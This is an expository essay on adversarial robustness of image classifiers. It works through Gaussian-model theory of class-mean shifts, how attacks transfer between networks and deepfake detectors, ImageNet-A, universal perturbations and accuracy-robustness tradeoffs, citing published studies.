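A shift aimed at one classifier also hits the others. If another classifier has direction v, its overlap with the shift is v·Δ = c(v·u), and v·u is the cosine of the angle between the two classifiers. It therefore loses

(cosine of its angle with the target) × (the target's loss).

A classifier that points in the same direction as the target loses as much as the target does, one at a right angle to the target loses nothing, and one at more than a right angle gains.

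To see what cosines to expect, it helps to have a specific training method. The simplest is to multiply every training example by its label and take the average. The result is μ plus some leftover noise, which shrinks as the sample grows. (Miller and colleagues used logistic and ridge regression for their linear classifiers, and both approach this average when the penalty on large weights is strong.) In a single example, the squared length of the noise is about 100 times that of the mean. Averaging n examples cuts it to 100/n times. Two classifiers that use the same coordinates but learned from separate samples have μ in common and nothing else, so their cosine is about

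1 / (1 + 100/n) = n / (n + 100).

That gives a cosine of 0.5 for samples of 100 and 0.23 for samples of 30. If the samples overlap, the classifiers also share some of their noise, and the cosine rises to (n + 100m/n)/(n + 100), where n is the sample size and m is the number of shared examples. For two samples of 100 that share half their examples, the cosine is 0.75.

The table applies the rule to a second classifier that, like the target, has a clean accuracy of 95%.

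| Relation to the target | Cosine | Accuracy at c = −0.03 | Accuracy at c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 1 | 75% | 0% |
| Samples of 100, half in common | 0.75 | 79% | 0% |
| Separate samples of 100 | 0.50 | 82% | 0% |
| Separate samples of 30 | 0.23 | 85% | 0.6% |
| Independent errors spread over all 100,000 coordinates | 0.003 | 87.5% | 86.6% |

Training on separate data helps a good deal against a weak attack but hardly at all against the full budget. At c = −1, any 95% classifier whose cosine with the target exceeds 0.073 does worse than chance. Only the pair in the last row has a cosine below that threshold. Their errors are unrelated, so they share only the small part of each that points along μ, which gives a cosine of 0.052 × 0.052 ≈ 0.003. Two accurate classifiers would need unrelated errors like these to be nearly perpendicular, which is a stricter condition than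 being trained independently.

The classifiers that Miller and colleagues simulated don't meet that condition. They all learned from the first examples of one training set and used the first coordinates of each example, so they share much of their error. Miller and colleagues picked one of them as the target, set c = −0.03 and plotted every model's accuracy after the shift against its clean accuracy. The linear trend that had held for random shifts broke down, and the targeted classifier deviated from it the most.

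The points stop forming a line because they drop by different amounts when the classifiers' cosines with the target differ. A classifier that uses 100 coordinates has a cosine of only about √(100/3,000) ≈ 0.18 with a target that uses 3,000, even if both average the same examples, so it would lose less than a fifth as much as the target.

Being perpendicular to the other classifiers does not protect a classifier from an adversary who targets them all at once. Suppose N classifiers with 95% clean accuracy are all perpendicular to one another. The adversary can add up their directions, scale the sum to length 1 and push the opposite way. The shift's overlap with each classifier is −1/√N, so each loses 15.8/√N probits. A loss of 1.15 probits reduces a classifier to guessing, so one shift within the budget can do this to as many as 188 classifiers.

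The cosine rule also shows how well an adversary needs to know the target. An adversary who can't see it might train a substitute and choose the shift against that instead. At full budget, a cosine of 0.073 between the substitute and the target is enough to reduce the 95% classifier to guessing, so the substitute can be off by almost 86°.

### Attacks that transfer between networks

An attack transfers if a change computed against one network, the source, also fools another. Two neural networks, which have no single weight vector, can be compared by their gradients at each image. A gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each input number increases. Close to that image, it plays the role that the weights play in a linear classifier, so the cosine between the two networks' gradients is the natural counterpart of v·u.

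In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) recount that Goodfellow and colleagues used evidence from small images to argue that attacks transfer between models because the changes line up with a model's weights. A 2017 study found that this explanation didn't hold for networks trained on ImageNet.

Ordinary image networks are close to perpendicular in this sense. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked a standard ResNet-50 with the usual step-by-step method at ε = 4/255, using 500 photographs that all their networks had classified correctly. The altered photographs fooled the ResNet-50 every time, but they fooled three other standard networks only 3.4%, 1.4% and 3.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues also mapped whether raising each colour value in an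 image would raise the loss, lower it or barely change it. The similarity of these maps between standard networks was near zero.

The maps were consistently similar between adversarially trained networks, and attacks transferred between these networks better, relative to the success of direct attacks. Direct attacks on such a network succeeded on 14% to 42% of the photographs, and attacks made against another adversarially trained network succeeded about a tenth to a third as often. So two networks can each be hard to attack and still share weaknesses, which agrees with the cosine rule.

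However, the low figures for standard networks depend on the attack. An attack designed to transfer between networks, again computed on the standard ResNet-50, fooled the other three an average of 14.3% of the time with a bound of 4/255 and 71.9% with a bound of 16/255. Wang and colleagues warn that changes this large may work partly by degrading the image, in which case success would be weak evidence of shared directions.

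*FlyHack* (2026), which compares 50 models of a fly's visual system with six small convolutional networks, reports a result that doesn't fit the cosine rule. Pairs of convolutional networks of the same size had gradients with an average cosine of −0.08. If they were linear classifiers, an attack on one should have slightly helped the other. Yet at a fixed bound, half the attacks transferred between them. The rule is exact for a linear classifier at any distance, but a network's gradient can change direction as the image changes, so a cosine measured at the original image may be a poor guide to an attack's effect at the edge of the permitted range.

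The most systematic evidence on what makes attacks transfer comes from deepfake detectors, networks that label a face as real or manipulated. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) built 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (ordinary photographs or face recognition) and five sets of training data. They attacked each detector on 2,000 manipulated images at ε = 8/255 and tested the attacked images on the other 59, for a total of 3,540 pairs of source and target.

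They used two attacks, a version of AutoAttack and one called CW–EOT, which looks for a change that still works after the image is slightly rotated, moved and rescaled, with noise added. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on average against the detector they were computed on. Against the other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time on average and CW–EOT 19.5%.

Mamede and colleagues then compared pairs of detectors that shared a given feature against pairs that didn't, holding the other features fixed. The figures are percentage points added to the success rate.

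| Shared feature | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | +22.3 | +13.5 |
| Pretraining | +9.4 | +21.3 |
| Training data | +3.2 | +19.0 |
| Broad type only (convolutional or transformer) | +3.7 | +7.1 |

Shared training data make networks fail together, as in the Gaussian model, but the size of the effect varies about sixfold between the attacks, and under AutoAttack the network's design matters far more than the data. The attacks may differ partly because CW–EOT has to find changes that survive small disturbances, and these are less likely to depend on details peculiar to the source. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they couldn't measure how much of the variation comes from chance differences between training runs.

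The averages also make the detectors look safer than they are. Mamede and colleagues checked, for each image and each target, whether any of the changes computed on the other 59 detectors would have worked. On average, at least one worked for 96.4% of the images. The figure was still 64.5% after excluding detectors that shared the target's design or were trained on all of its training data. An attacker who can't see the target's outputs wouldn't know which change to use, so these figures are the most such an attacker could achieve with a single attempt. An attacker who can keep trying could get closer to them.

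Klause and Bunzel measured how similarly pairs of convolutional networks respond to the same images, layer by layer, to predict whether attacks transfer between them. They report that a decision tree given these similarities predicted the success of some kinds of transferred attack with over 90% accuracy. Their results varied between subsets of the data, and they don't claim that the method generalises.

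### Photographs selected against a ResNet-50

An adversary can also select existing images instead of altering them. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A this way in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes and ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one confusion could appear, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx, and picked clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the network filter and 80 made it into the final set of 7,500 images.

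Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A pictures correctly, roughly the accuracy ordinary classifiers achieve on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes. A newly trained ResNet-50 that was not used to select the pictures scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A, and the larger ResNet-152 scored 6.1%. The best transformer they tested, a different kind of network, scored 28.2%.

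These errors carry over to other networks much more readily than errors caused by the small changes that Wang and colleagues computed against a ResNet-50. This is probably because selection favours photographs that are difficult for any network of the period, such as those with a misleading background. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that networks tended to predict "hummingbird" whenever a photograph contained a hummingbird feeder. A shift along −u in the Gaussian model isn't difficult for every classifier, because it hardly affects one along μ.

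Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Less accurate models scored close to 0.5%, the rate expected from guessing among 200 classes. The steep climb described earlier starts only above ResNet-50, and they had to fit separate lines to the two sides. Part of the bend results from how ImageNet-A was made. The filter keeps ResNet-50's accuracy near zero, so weaker models have almost no room to do worse, while a stronger model's accuracy rises with every photograph it classifies correctly that ResNet-50 couldn't.

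So ImageNet-A resembles the chosen Δ in that the test data depend on a particular classifier, and the linear trend fails around that classifier. But ImageNet-A has no norm bound, so we can't compare its effect with the √d ratio. Its photographs are different pictures, not slightly altered versions of the originals, and by a standard measure of distance between image collections they are about 50 times as far from ImageNet's validation set as ImageNet's own test set is.

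Since nobody repeats the selection when a new model arrives, such a test can quickly go out of date. Taori and colleagues give the example of Swag, a language test whose makers filtered it against the models of the time. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later BERT, a new language model, scored 86%. ImageNet-A has lasted longer. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents an image network trained without labels, still lists it among the hard tests.

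## Is a shift of the class means the same as an adversarial example?

The chosen shift in the Gaussian model moves every example of a class by the same vector, whereas an attacker who makes adversarial examples can change each input differently. Miller and colleagues nevertheless describe their shift as "precisely the Gaussian model of adversarial examples" that Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. The two kinds of attack reduce accuracy by exactly the same amount for linear classifiers with two classes, but their effects can differ greatly for other classifiers.

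### Who moves first

Schmidt and colleagues use the same two-class Gaussian model as before, without any shift. (They write θ* for the mean. Here μ is still the mean and θ the classifier's weights.)

They judge a classifier f by its robust classification error:

robust error = P( some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y )

Robust accuracy is the probability that an example x has no misclassified x′ near it. The adversary looks for x′ after seeing x, so it can change two examples of the same class in opposite directions.

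In Miller and colleagues' setting, the adversary sees the classifier and chooses one Δ before any test examples are drawn. Each example x with label y then becomes x + yβΔ. An adversary who makes adversarial examples sees each example first and can change it separately. If those changes can be as large as ε = β, they can include the shift Δ produces, so robust accuracy is never higher than accuracy after the worst shift of the means. Whether it is lower depends on the shape of the classifier's decision boundary.

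### The worst change for a linear classifier

A linear classifier is right when y(θ·x) is positive. Adding a change δ to the example gives

y θ·(x + δ) = y θ·x + y θ·δ.

The adversary controls only the last term, which doesn't depend on x, so the best δ is the same for every example of a class.

- Under an ℓ2 bound, the adversary uses the full length ε in the direction opposite to yθ. The worst change is δ = −yεθ/‖θ‖, and it lowers the left-hand side by ε‖θ‖.
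- Under an ℓ∞ bound, the adversary can set each coordinate independently, and moves each one by ε in the harmful direction. The worst change is δ = −yε·sign(θ), and it lowers the left-hand side by ε‖θ‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights.

The three-pixel classifier with weights (1, −2, 2) has an ℓ2 norm of 3 and an ℓ1 norm of 5. With ε = 0.03, the ℓ∞ adversary lowers the score of a class +1 image by 0.15, which was enough to flip the label in the earlier example, where the score started at 0.1. The ℓ2 adversary lowers that score by only 0.09, to 0.01, so the label doesn't change.

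Adding the worst ℓ2 change to every example moves the mean of class +1 from μ to μ − εθ/‖θ‖ and the mean of class −1 to the negative of that vector. This is Miller and colleagues' shift with βc = −ε. An adversary who works example by example might leave alone those that are already misclassified or too far from the boundary to flip. The same examples end up misclassified either way, because moving those examples too would leave the first group wrong and the second group right.

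The formula for robust accuracy follows directly. As before, y(θ·x) is normal with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, and the classifier withstands the attack when it exceeds the adversary's reduction. So

robust accuracy = Φ( (θ·μ − ε‖θ‖*) / (σ‖θ‖) ),

where ‖θ‖* is the ℓ2 norm of θ for an ℓ2 bound and the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ bound. (Mathematicians call it the dual norm.) Schmidt and colleagues derive the same condition for withstanding the attack, and then use a simpler upper bound on the error instead of Φ. Setting ε to zero gives back clean accuracy.

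In the simulation, the target classifier had 75% accuracy under a shift with c = −0.03. This formula gives the same value for its robust accuracy at ε = 0.015 in the ℓ2 norm, on data whose means have already shrunk by a factor of 0.7.

The equality holds only for two classes. With three or more, a linear classifier has a separate flat boundary between each pair of classes, and the easiest wrong class to push an example into depends on which boundary it is near. A single shift per class therefore can't be the best attack on every example.

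### What "precisely" leaves out

Miller and colleagues limit the ℓ2 length of the shift, while Schmidt and colleagues state their theorems for the ℓ∞ norm. The simulation has a mean of length 1 and noise of about 0.032 per coordinate. Schmidt and colleagues use a mean of length about √d, so its typical coordinate has size about 1, and let the noise grow as d^(1/4).

The scaling is mostly a choice of units. Multiplying the simulated data by √100,000 ≈ 316 gives a mean of length 316 and noise of 10 per coordinate, and doesn't change any linear classifier's predictions. The full shift of 0.5 becomes 158, which is also the ℓ2 length of a change that moves all 100,000 coordinates by 0.5.

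The norm matters more. The simulated classifiers use at most 3,000 coordinates. An ℓ2 adversary can concentrate its entire shift, of length 158, in those coordinates. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.5 can move each of them by only 0.5, so its shift in those coordinates has length at most 0.5 × √3,000 ≈ 27. The damage drops from 15.8 probits to at most 2.7. That could still reduce the 95% classifier's accuracy to about 6%, so both adversaries succeed easily here, but with a smaller ε, success could depend on the norm.

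The papers also have different purposes. Schmidt and colleagues ask how much training data robustness requires, so they test each classifier against the change that lowers its accuracy most. Miller and colleagues study what breaks the linear trend, so they choose one shift against one target classifier and test every classifier on the same shifted data. Only the target's accuracy on those data is its robust accuracy. The other classifiers would do worse against shifts aimed at them, so a plot of all the classifiers' accuracies under this shift isn't a plot of robust accuracy.

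Schmidt and colleagues distinguish an adversary who alters individual examples from one who may only alter the distribution, and they point out that their main lower bound covers both. The proof applies the same change to every example in a class, so the adversary can apply that change to the class mean instead.

### Curved boundaries

Suppose the examples of one class lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the classifier correctly accepts all of them because it accepts everything inside a circle of radius 1.1 with the same centre. An adversary who can move each example separately by 0.2 can push them all outward across the boundary. Shifting the class mean by 0.2 moves every example in the same direction, which takes some away from the centre and others towards it, so only 36% cross the boundary.

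In high dimensions the gap can be almost total. One example is the Gaussian model with 10,000 coordinates, means of length 100 and σ = 1, with a classifier that answers +1 for every point within a distance of 103 from μ. The length of the noise in an example rarely differs from 100 by more than 2, so nearly all of class +1 falls within that distance. Examples of class −1 are about 224 away from μ, so clean accuracy is above 99.99%.

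Now let ε be 6 in the ℓ2 norm. Moving each class +1 example outward by 6 raises the typical distance from 100 to 106, and more than 99.99% of the class crosses the boundary. Shifting the whole class by 6 in any one direction raises the typical distance only to √(100² + 6²) ≈ 100.2, because the shift is almost perpendicular to the noise in each example. Fewer than one example in 10,000 crosses. Robust accuracy over both classes is therefore about 50%, while accuracy after the worst shift of the means is still above 99.99%. A shared shift would need a length of about 25 to carry a typical example over the boundary, while a change chosen for that example alone would need a length of 3.

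Nobody would choose this classifier for Gaussian data, because a flat boundary halfway between the means does better. But the problem doesn't show up in its clean accuracy or in its accuracy under a shift of the means.

### One change for every photograph

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) shows that adding the same change to every photograph, whatever its class, can fool a neural network on many of them, even though its boundaries are also curved. Finding such a change is harder than shifting the class means, which allows a different change for each class. Against a linear classifier with two equally common classes, a single change can fool at most half the examples, because a change that lowers accuracy on one class cannot lower it on the other.

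Their method goes through a set of training photographs one at a time. If the current change doesn't yet fool the network on a photograph, the method adds the smallest extra change that does, then trims the total back to the norm bound. It repeats this until the change fools enough of the photographs. With 10,000 ImageNet photographs and an ℓ∞ bound of 10 steps out of 255, the resulting change altered the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. On the CaffeNet network, random changes of the same ℓ2 length altered 10% of the labels, while the universal change altered 85%.

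*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) reports that later methods did even better. The table gives the share of labels changed. Its last column covers methods that don't use the network's original training data.

| Network | First method (2016) | Best by 2021 | Best without the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 90.5% | 87.6% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
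| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 90.2% | 79.9% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that the classifier gave most of the altered photographs one of a few labels. That probably explains how one change can exceed the 50% limit. With 1,000 classes, pushing every photograph towards one label helps only the few that belong to that class.

A universal change computed on VGG-19 also fooled five other networks between 54% and 74% of the time. The separate changes that Wang and colleagues computed on a ResNet-50 fooled other standard networks much less often. The comparison is rough, since the universal changes were two and a half times as large and were tested on older networks.

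It is less clear why such changes exist. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) compares two explanations. The first assumes that boundaries are flat near each photograph, so a shared change can work only if they face in similar directions. Networks' boundaries do, but not closely enough to explain how small the universal changes are. The second is that a network's boundary bends sharply around the photographs in a few directions, which many photographs share, and is nearly flat in most others. The spherical boundary above bends gently and equally in every direction, so no direction stands out.

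They tested this on a small CIFAR-10 network, using only 100 training images to find the shared directions and then picking random changes within them. These changes fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length that ordinary random noise would need. This strongly supports the curvature account, at least for that network. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) adds that the argument works for boundaries that bend either way, and that only flat directions are harmless. But a review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), cautions that the distance to the boundary determines how easily a network is fooled on an image, and that curvature is only correlated with that distance. Zhang and colleagues describe a rival explanation, in which the universal change contains features of some class and the network responds to those features while the photograph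 acts as noise, but they considered the question unsettled.

### One change per class

The adversarial attack most like a shift of the class means applies the same change to every image in a class, with a separate change for each class. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) computed such changes directly from a network's weights, without any training images. These changes fooled ImageNet networks 34% to 51% of the time.

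In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared using one change for all images with using a separate change for each class. At ε = 8/255, one change for all images cut the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network from 94.9% to 20.9%, and accuracy fell in every class except birds. With one change per class, accuracy dropped to around 10% or less in every class. Benz and colleagues say such changes are no use as a practical attack, because the attacker wouldn't know an image's true class. That seems too strong, since an attacker can usually look at the image.

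They also trained networks to resist shared changes, and tested every network with a single change for all images:

| How the CIFAR-10 network (a ResNet-18) was trained | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one shared change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.9% | 20.9% |
| Against a separate change for each image | 83.8% | 82.6% |
| Against one change for all images | 93.7% | 88.5% |
| Against one change per class | 93.6% | 93.0% |

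The network in the second row, which had ordinary adversarial training, lost 1.2 points to the shared change. Networks of this kind on the RobustBench leaderboard lose an average of 34 points to separate changes with the same bound. The leaderboard networks are different ones, and the search for a shared change may have missed stronger ones, but neither is likely to explain such a large difference. Resistance to a shared change is therefore weak evidence of robust accuracy.

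### Adversarial examples as a distribution shift

Changing each example separately also shifts the distribution, since the altered examples have a distribution of their own. The Wasserstein distance can be used to describe which distributions an adversary can reach. A distribution can be pictured as a heap of probability mass, which is turned into another distribution by moving each bit of mass to a new place. The ∞-Wasserstein distance between the two is the longest distance any mass has to travel, under the plan that makes this longest distance as short as possible. The adversary must keep labels the same, and the ball of radius ε around the original distribution contains every distribution it can produce without moving any mass further than ε.

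Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) note in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* that an adversary who can pick any distribution in this ball is exactly as strong as one who can change each example by up to ε. Making the worst permitted change to each example gives a distribution in the ball. Every other distribution in the ball also comes from moving each example by at most ε, so none can cause more errors. Robust accuracy is therefore the lowest accuracy on any distribution in the ball.

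A shift of the class means by ε is one member of this ball, in which every point of a class moves by the same vector. With a two-class linear classifier, a shift in the worst direction lowers accuracy as much as any other member can. Other members lower it far more when the boundary is spherical.

Some researchers limit only the average movement. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the smallest average distance that mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Order 2 uses the root mean square distance instead, which gives long moves more weight. If no mass moves further than ε, neither average can exceed ε, so an adversary under an average limit is at least as strong as one who must respect the same limit on every example.

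Limiting every movement to ε is different from limiting the average movement to ε. Suppose ε is 0.8, two equally likely examples of class +1 lie at 1 and 3 on a line, and the classifier predicts +1 only for positive numbers. If no mass can move more than 0.8, neither example reaches zero, and accuracy stays at 100%. If only the average is limited, the adversary can move the example at 1 to 0 and leave the other alone. The average movement is then 0.5, and accuracy falls to 50%. The adversary can also split mass, using the remaining 0.3 to move a tenth of the total from 3 to 0, which lowers accuracy to 40%.

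The same thing happens in the Gaussian model, for example with a linear classifier that has 95% clean accuracy and an ℓ2 limit of half the noise's standard deviation. If the limit applies to the average distance examples are moved, the adversary does best by moving correctly classified examples just across the boundary, starting with the closest, until the average reaches the limit.

| What the limit applies to | Lowest accuracy |
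|---|---|
| Every example (order ∞) | 87% |
| Root mean square movement (order 2) | 62% |
| Average movement (order 1) | 47% |

Shifting both means by the full limit is allowed in all three cases and lowers accuracy to 87%. When the limit is on the average distance examples move, this shift uses most of the allowed movement on examples that don't cross the boundary, so it is no longer the worst case, even for a linear classifier.

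## Does clean accuracy determine robust accuracy for linear classifiers on Gaussian data?

For two equally common Gaussian classes, a linear classifier's robust accuracy in probits is its clean accuracy in probits minus ε‖θ‖*/(σ‖θ‖). Clean accuracy therefore determines robust accuracy if that loss is the same for every classifier. Under an ℓ2 bound, ‖θ‖* is just ‖θ‖ and cancels, which leaves

probit robust accuracy = probit clean accuracy − ε/σ.

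Nothing about the classifier remains in the loss. On probit axes, all linear classifiers fall on a line with slope 1, at a height ε/σ below the diagonal, and R² is exactly 1. If ε equals σ, for example, every classifier loses one probit:

| Clean accuracy | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 50% | 84.1% | 97.7% |

This is consistent with the earlier result that a chosen shift destroys the linear trend. In that case, one shift was aimed at a single classifier, and it lowered the probit accuracy of the others only in proportion to their cosine with the target. Here a separate attack is aimed at each classifier, so they all lose the full amount. In Miller and colleagues' simulation, an attack with ε = 0.015 would lower every linear classifier's accuracy by 0.47 probits, which would reduce a clean accuracy of 95% to 88%.

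Under these conditions, the most accurate linear classifier is also the most robust one. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves that the linear classifier along μ has the highest robust accuracy of all classifiers, including those with curved boundaries. But the exact relation between clean and robust accuracy holds only for flat boundaries. The spherical classifier of the last section had almost perfect clean accuracy and lost half of it to an attack that would hardly affect a linear classifier on the same data.

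### When one class is rare

The most accurate classifier is not the most robust one when the classes are unequal in size. Suppose the data has a single coordinate with σ = 1, class +1 has mean 2 and makes up 10% of the data, and class −1 has mean −2. The classifier answers +1 above some threshold. A threshold of ln(9)/(2 × 2) ≈ 0.55 gives the highest clean accuracy. It is closer to the rare class's mean because the common class makes up more of the data. An attack with ε = 1 in effect moves the means to 1 and −1. The classes then overlap more, so the threshold that gives the highest robust accuracy is larger, at ln(9)/(2 × 1) ≈ 1.10.

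| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy on the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 98.8% | 91.3% | 67% |
| 1.10 | 98.1% | 93.0% | 46% |

Dobriban and colleagues prove that when one class is more common than the other, no classifier maximizes both clean and robust accuracy. In this example, the more robust threshold lowers clean accuracy only slightly, but its gain in robust accuracy comes entirely from the common class. If the rare class is tumours, few hospitals would want that threshold.

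Dobriban and colleagues also consider three classes arranged along a line, with 35% of the data in each outer class and 30% in the middle one. The most accurate classifier predicts the middle class on an interval, but a classifier that never predicts that class can be more robust. A small change in the parameters can also abruptly change which classifier is most robust.

### Ten thousand weak clues

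Under an ℓ∞ bound the loss is

ε‖θ‖₁ / (σ‖θ‖₂),

and this does depend on the classifier. The ratio of the two norms is 1 for a classifier that uses a single coordinate and √d for one that gives all d coordinates weights of the same size. Two equally accurate classifiers can therefore lose amounts that differ by a factor of up to √d.

For example, take σ = 1 and ε = 0.05, with one strong coordinate of mean 2 and 10,000 weak coordinates, each of mean 0.02. A weak coordinate alone is nearly useless, since its noise is 50 times its mean. But adding all 10,000 weak coordinates multiplies the mean by 10,000 and the noise by only 100, so their sum is exactly as informative as the strong coordinate. The most accurate classifier therefore uses every coordinate, with weights proportional to μ.

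| Coordinates used | Clean accuracy | Robust, ℓ∞, ε = 0.05 | Robust, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong one only | 97.7% | 97.4% | 93.3% |
| Weak ones only | 97.7% | 0.1% | 93.3% |
| All | 99.8% | 23% | 99.0% |

The first two classifiers have the same clean accuracy but very different robust accuracies under the ℓ∞ attack. The adversary shifts every weak coordinate by 0.05, which changes its mean from 0.02 to −0.03, so it now points to the wrong class. The classifier that adds up the weak coordinates loses 5 probits. The same shift only lowers the strong coordinate's mean from 2 to 1.95. The ℓ2 adversary has to divide its budget among the coordinates, so no classifier is more vulnerable to it than another.

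A classifier can also give the weak coordinates small weights. The next table keeps the strong coordinate's weight fixed and lists the weak coordinates' weights as multiples of their values in the most accurate classifier.

| Weights on the weak coordinates | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| 20% | 99.1% | 90.7% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 66% |
| 100% | 99.8% | 23% |

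The first 1.4-point gain in clean accuracy, to 99.1%, lowers robust accuracy by only about seven points, but the last 0.7-point gain lowers it by another 68. If 99.1% is accurate enough, stopping there is a much better tradeoff than training for clean accuracy alone.

The weights of the most robust linear classifier are the coordinates of μ, each shrunk towards zero by ε and set to zero if it would change sign. Dobriban and colleagues call this rule soft-thresholding. Here it leaves 1.95 for the strong coordinate and zero for the weak ones, so the classifier in the first row is already the most robust.

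Curved boundaries don't help here either. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) sets out the argument, which starts with an adversary that follows one fixed strategy. It moves each weak coordinate by 0.02 towards the other class, which is less than it is allowed, and the strong one by the full 0.05. The weak coordinates then have mean zero in both classes and carry no information. The strong one has mean 1.95, so no classifier can have an accuracy above Φ(1.95) = 97.4% on this data. The same limit holds when the adversary is free to choose its strategy, since it could choose this one, and the classifier that uses only the strong coordinate reaches this limit.

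The trade-off is this severe because ε exceeds the means of the weak coordinates. At ε = 0.01, the most accurate classifier keeps 98.3% robust accuracy, and the most robust one has 99.6% clean and 98.7% robust accuracy, so the two perform almost equally well. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove something similar for very flexible classifiers on much more general data, under any norm. The robust classifier's boundary stays within a distance of order √ε of the most accurate classifier's boundary, or of order ε if that boundary is regular enough. This is reassuring for small ε, but the example shows that ε must be small compared with the coordinates' means, since a bound of 0.05 is only a twentieth of the noise in each coordinate and still reverses 10,000 of the means.

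### A bound for every classifier

The worked example resembles a model that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used to prove that high clean accuracy can rule out robustness. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs are of two kinds:

- The first feature equals y with probability p, which is at least 1/2, and −y otherwise.
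- Each of d further features is normal with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, the first feature alone gives 95% accuracy. The average of the others has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d, so a classifier that uses only the sign of that average has an accuracy of Φ(η√d). This is above 99% once η reaches 3/√d, or 0.03 for 10,000 features. The adversary may change every feature by up to ε = 2η, here 0.06, which is too little to flip the sign of the first feature, since that feature is always 1 or −1.

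The theorem states that a classifier with a clean error rate of at most e has

robust accuracy ≤ e × p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the bound on robust accuracy is also 95%, which a classifier using only the first feature achieves.

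The proof needs only one attack. The adversary subtracts 2ηy from each weak feature, so its mean goes from ηy to −ηy, and the weak features of an attacked example have exactly the distribution they would have in the other class. Write A for the classifier's error rate on clean examples whose first feature is right, and B for its error rate on clean examples whose first feature is wrong. Then

e = pA + (1 − p)B.

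Now take an attacked example of class +1 whose first feature is right. Its first feature is +1 and its weak features look like those of class −1. A clean example of class −1 whose first feature is wrong looks just the same. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so it answers +1 equally often on both, and that answer is correct for the attacked example and an error for the clean one. The same holds with the classes exchanged. Accuracy on attacked examples with a right first feature is therefore B, and by the same reasoning it is A on those with a wrong one. Altogether

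accuracy under this attack = pB + (1 − p)A.

Multiplying e by p/(1 − p) gives pB + Ap²/(1 − p). Since p is at least 1/2, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so this product is at least the accuracy under attack. Robust accuracy is no higher than the accuracy under attack, which completes the proof.

The argument doesn't depend on the classifier being linear, the training method or the number of examples, so neither more data nor a better network can beat the bound. The attack makes the same change to every example of a class, so an adversary who can only shift the class means can carry it out.

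Tsipras and colleagues also show that standard training resolves this trade-off in favor of clean accuracy. When η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, a support vector machine (a common kind of linear classifier) trained on unlimited clean data has more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training instead gives the weak features zero weight, and both accuracies equal p.

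They looked for the same pattern in real images, using a linear classifier that tells handwritten fives from sevens, with attacks limited to an ℓ∞ bound of 0.2 on pixel values from 0 to 1. On the training images, standard training gave 98.4% clean accuracy and about 14% under attack, while adversarial training gave 94.1% and 76.1%. (Their figures for new images can't be right, because they show the adversarially trained classifier doing better under attack than on clean images.) The robust classifier ignored pixels whose correlation with the label was below a threshold, much as soft-thresholding would. Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels gave more robustness than adversarial training, which suggests that for a task this simple, the choice of features matters more than the training method.

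Which features are robust depends on the attack. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, take the same model and add an adversary with an ℓ1 bound, which limits the total size of the changes. A budget of 2 is enough to flip the first feature but has almost no effect when spread over thousands of weak features. They prove that no classifier does better than guessing on average over this attack and the ℓ∞ one. In the worked example, an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 2 reduces the accuracy of the classifier that uses only the strong coordinate to 50%, while the one that uses only the weak coordinates keeps 97.6%.

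### Two ideas of distance

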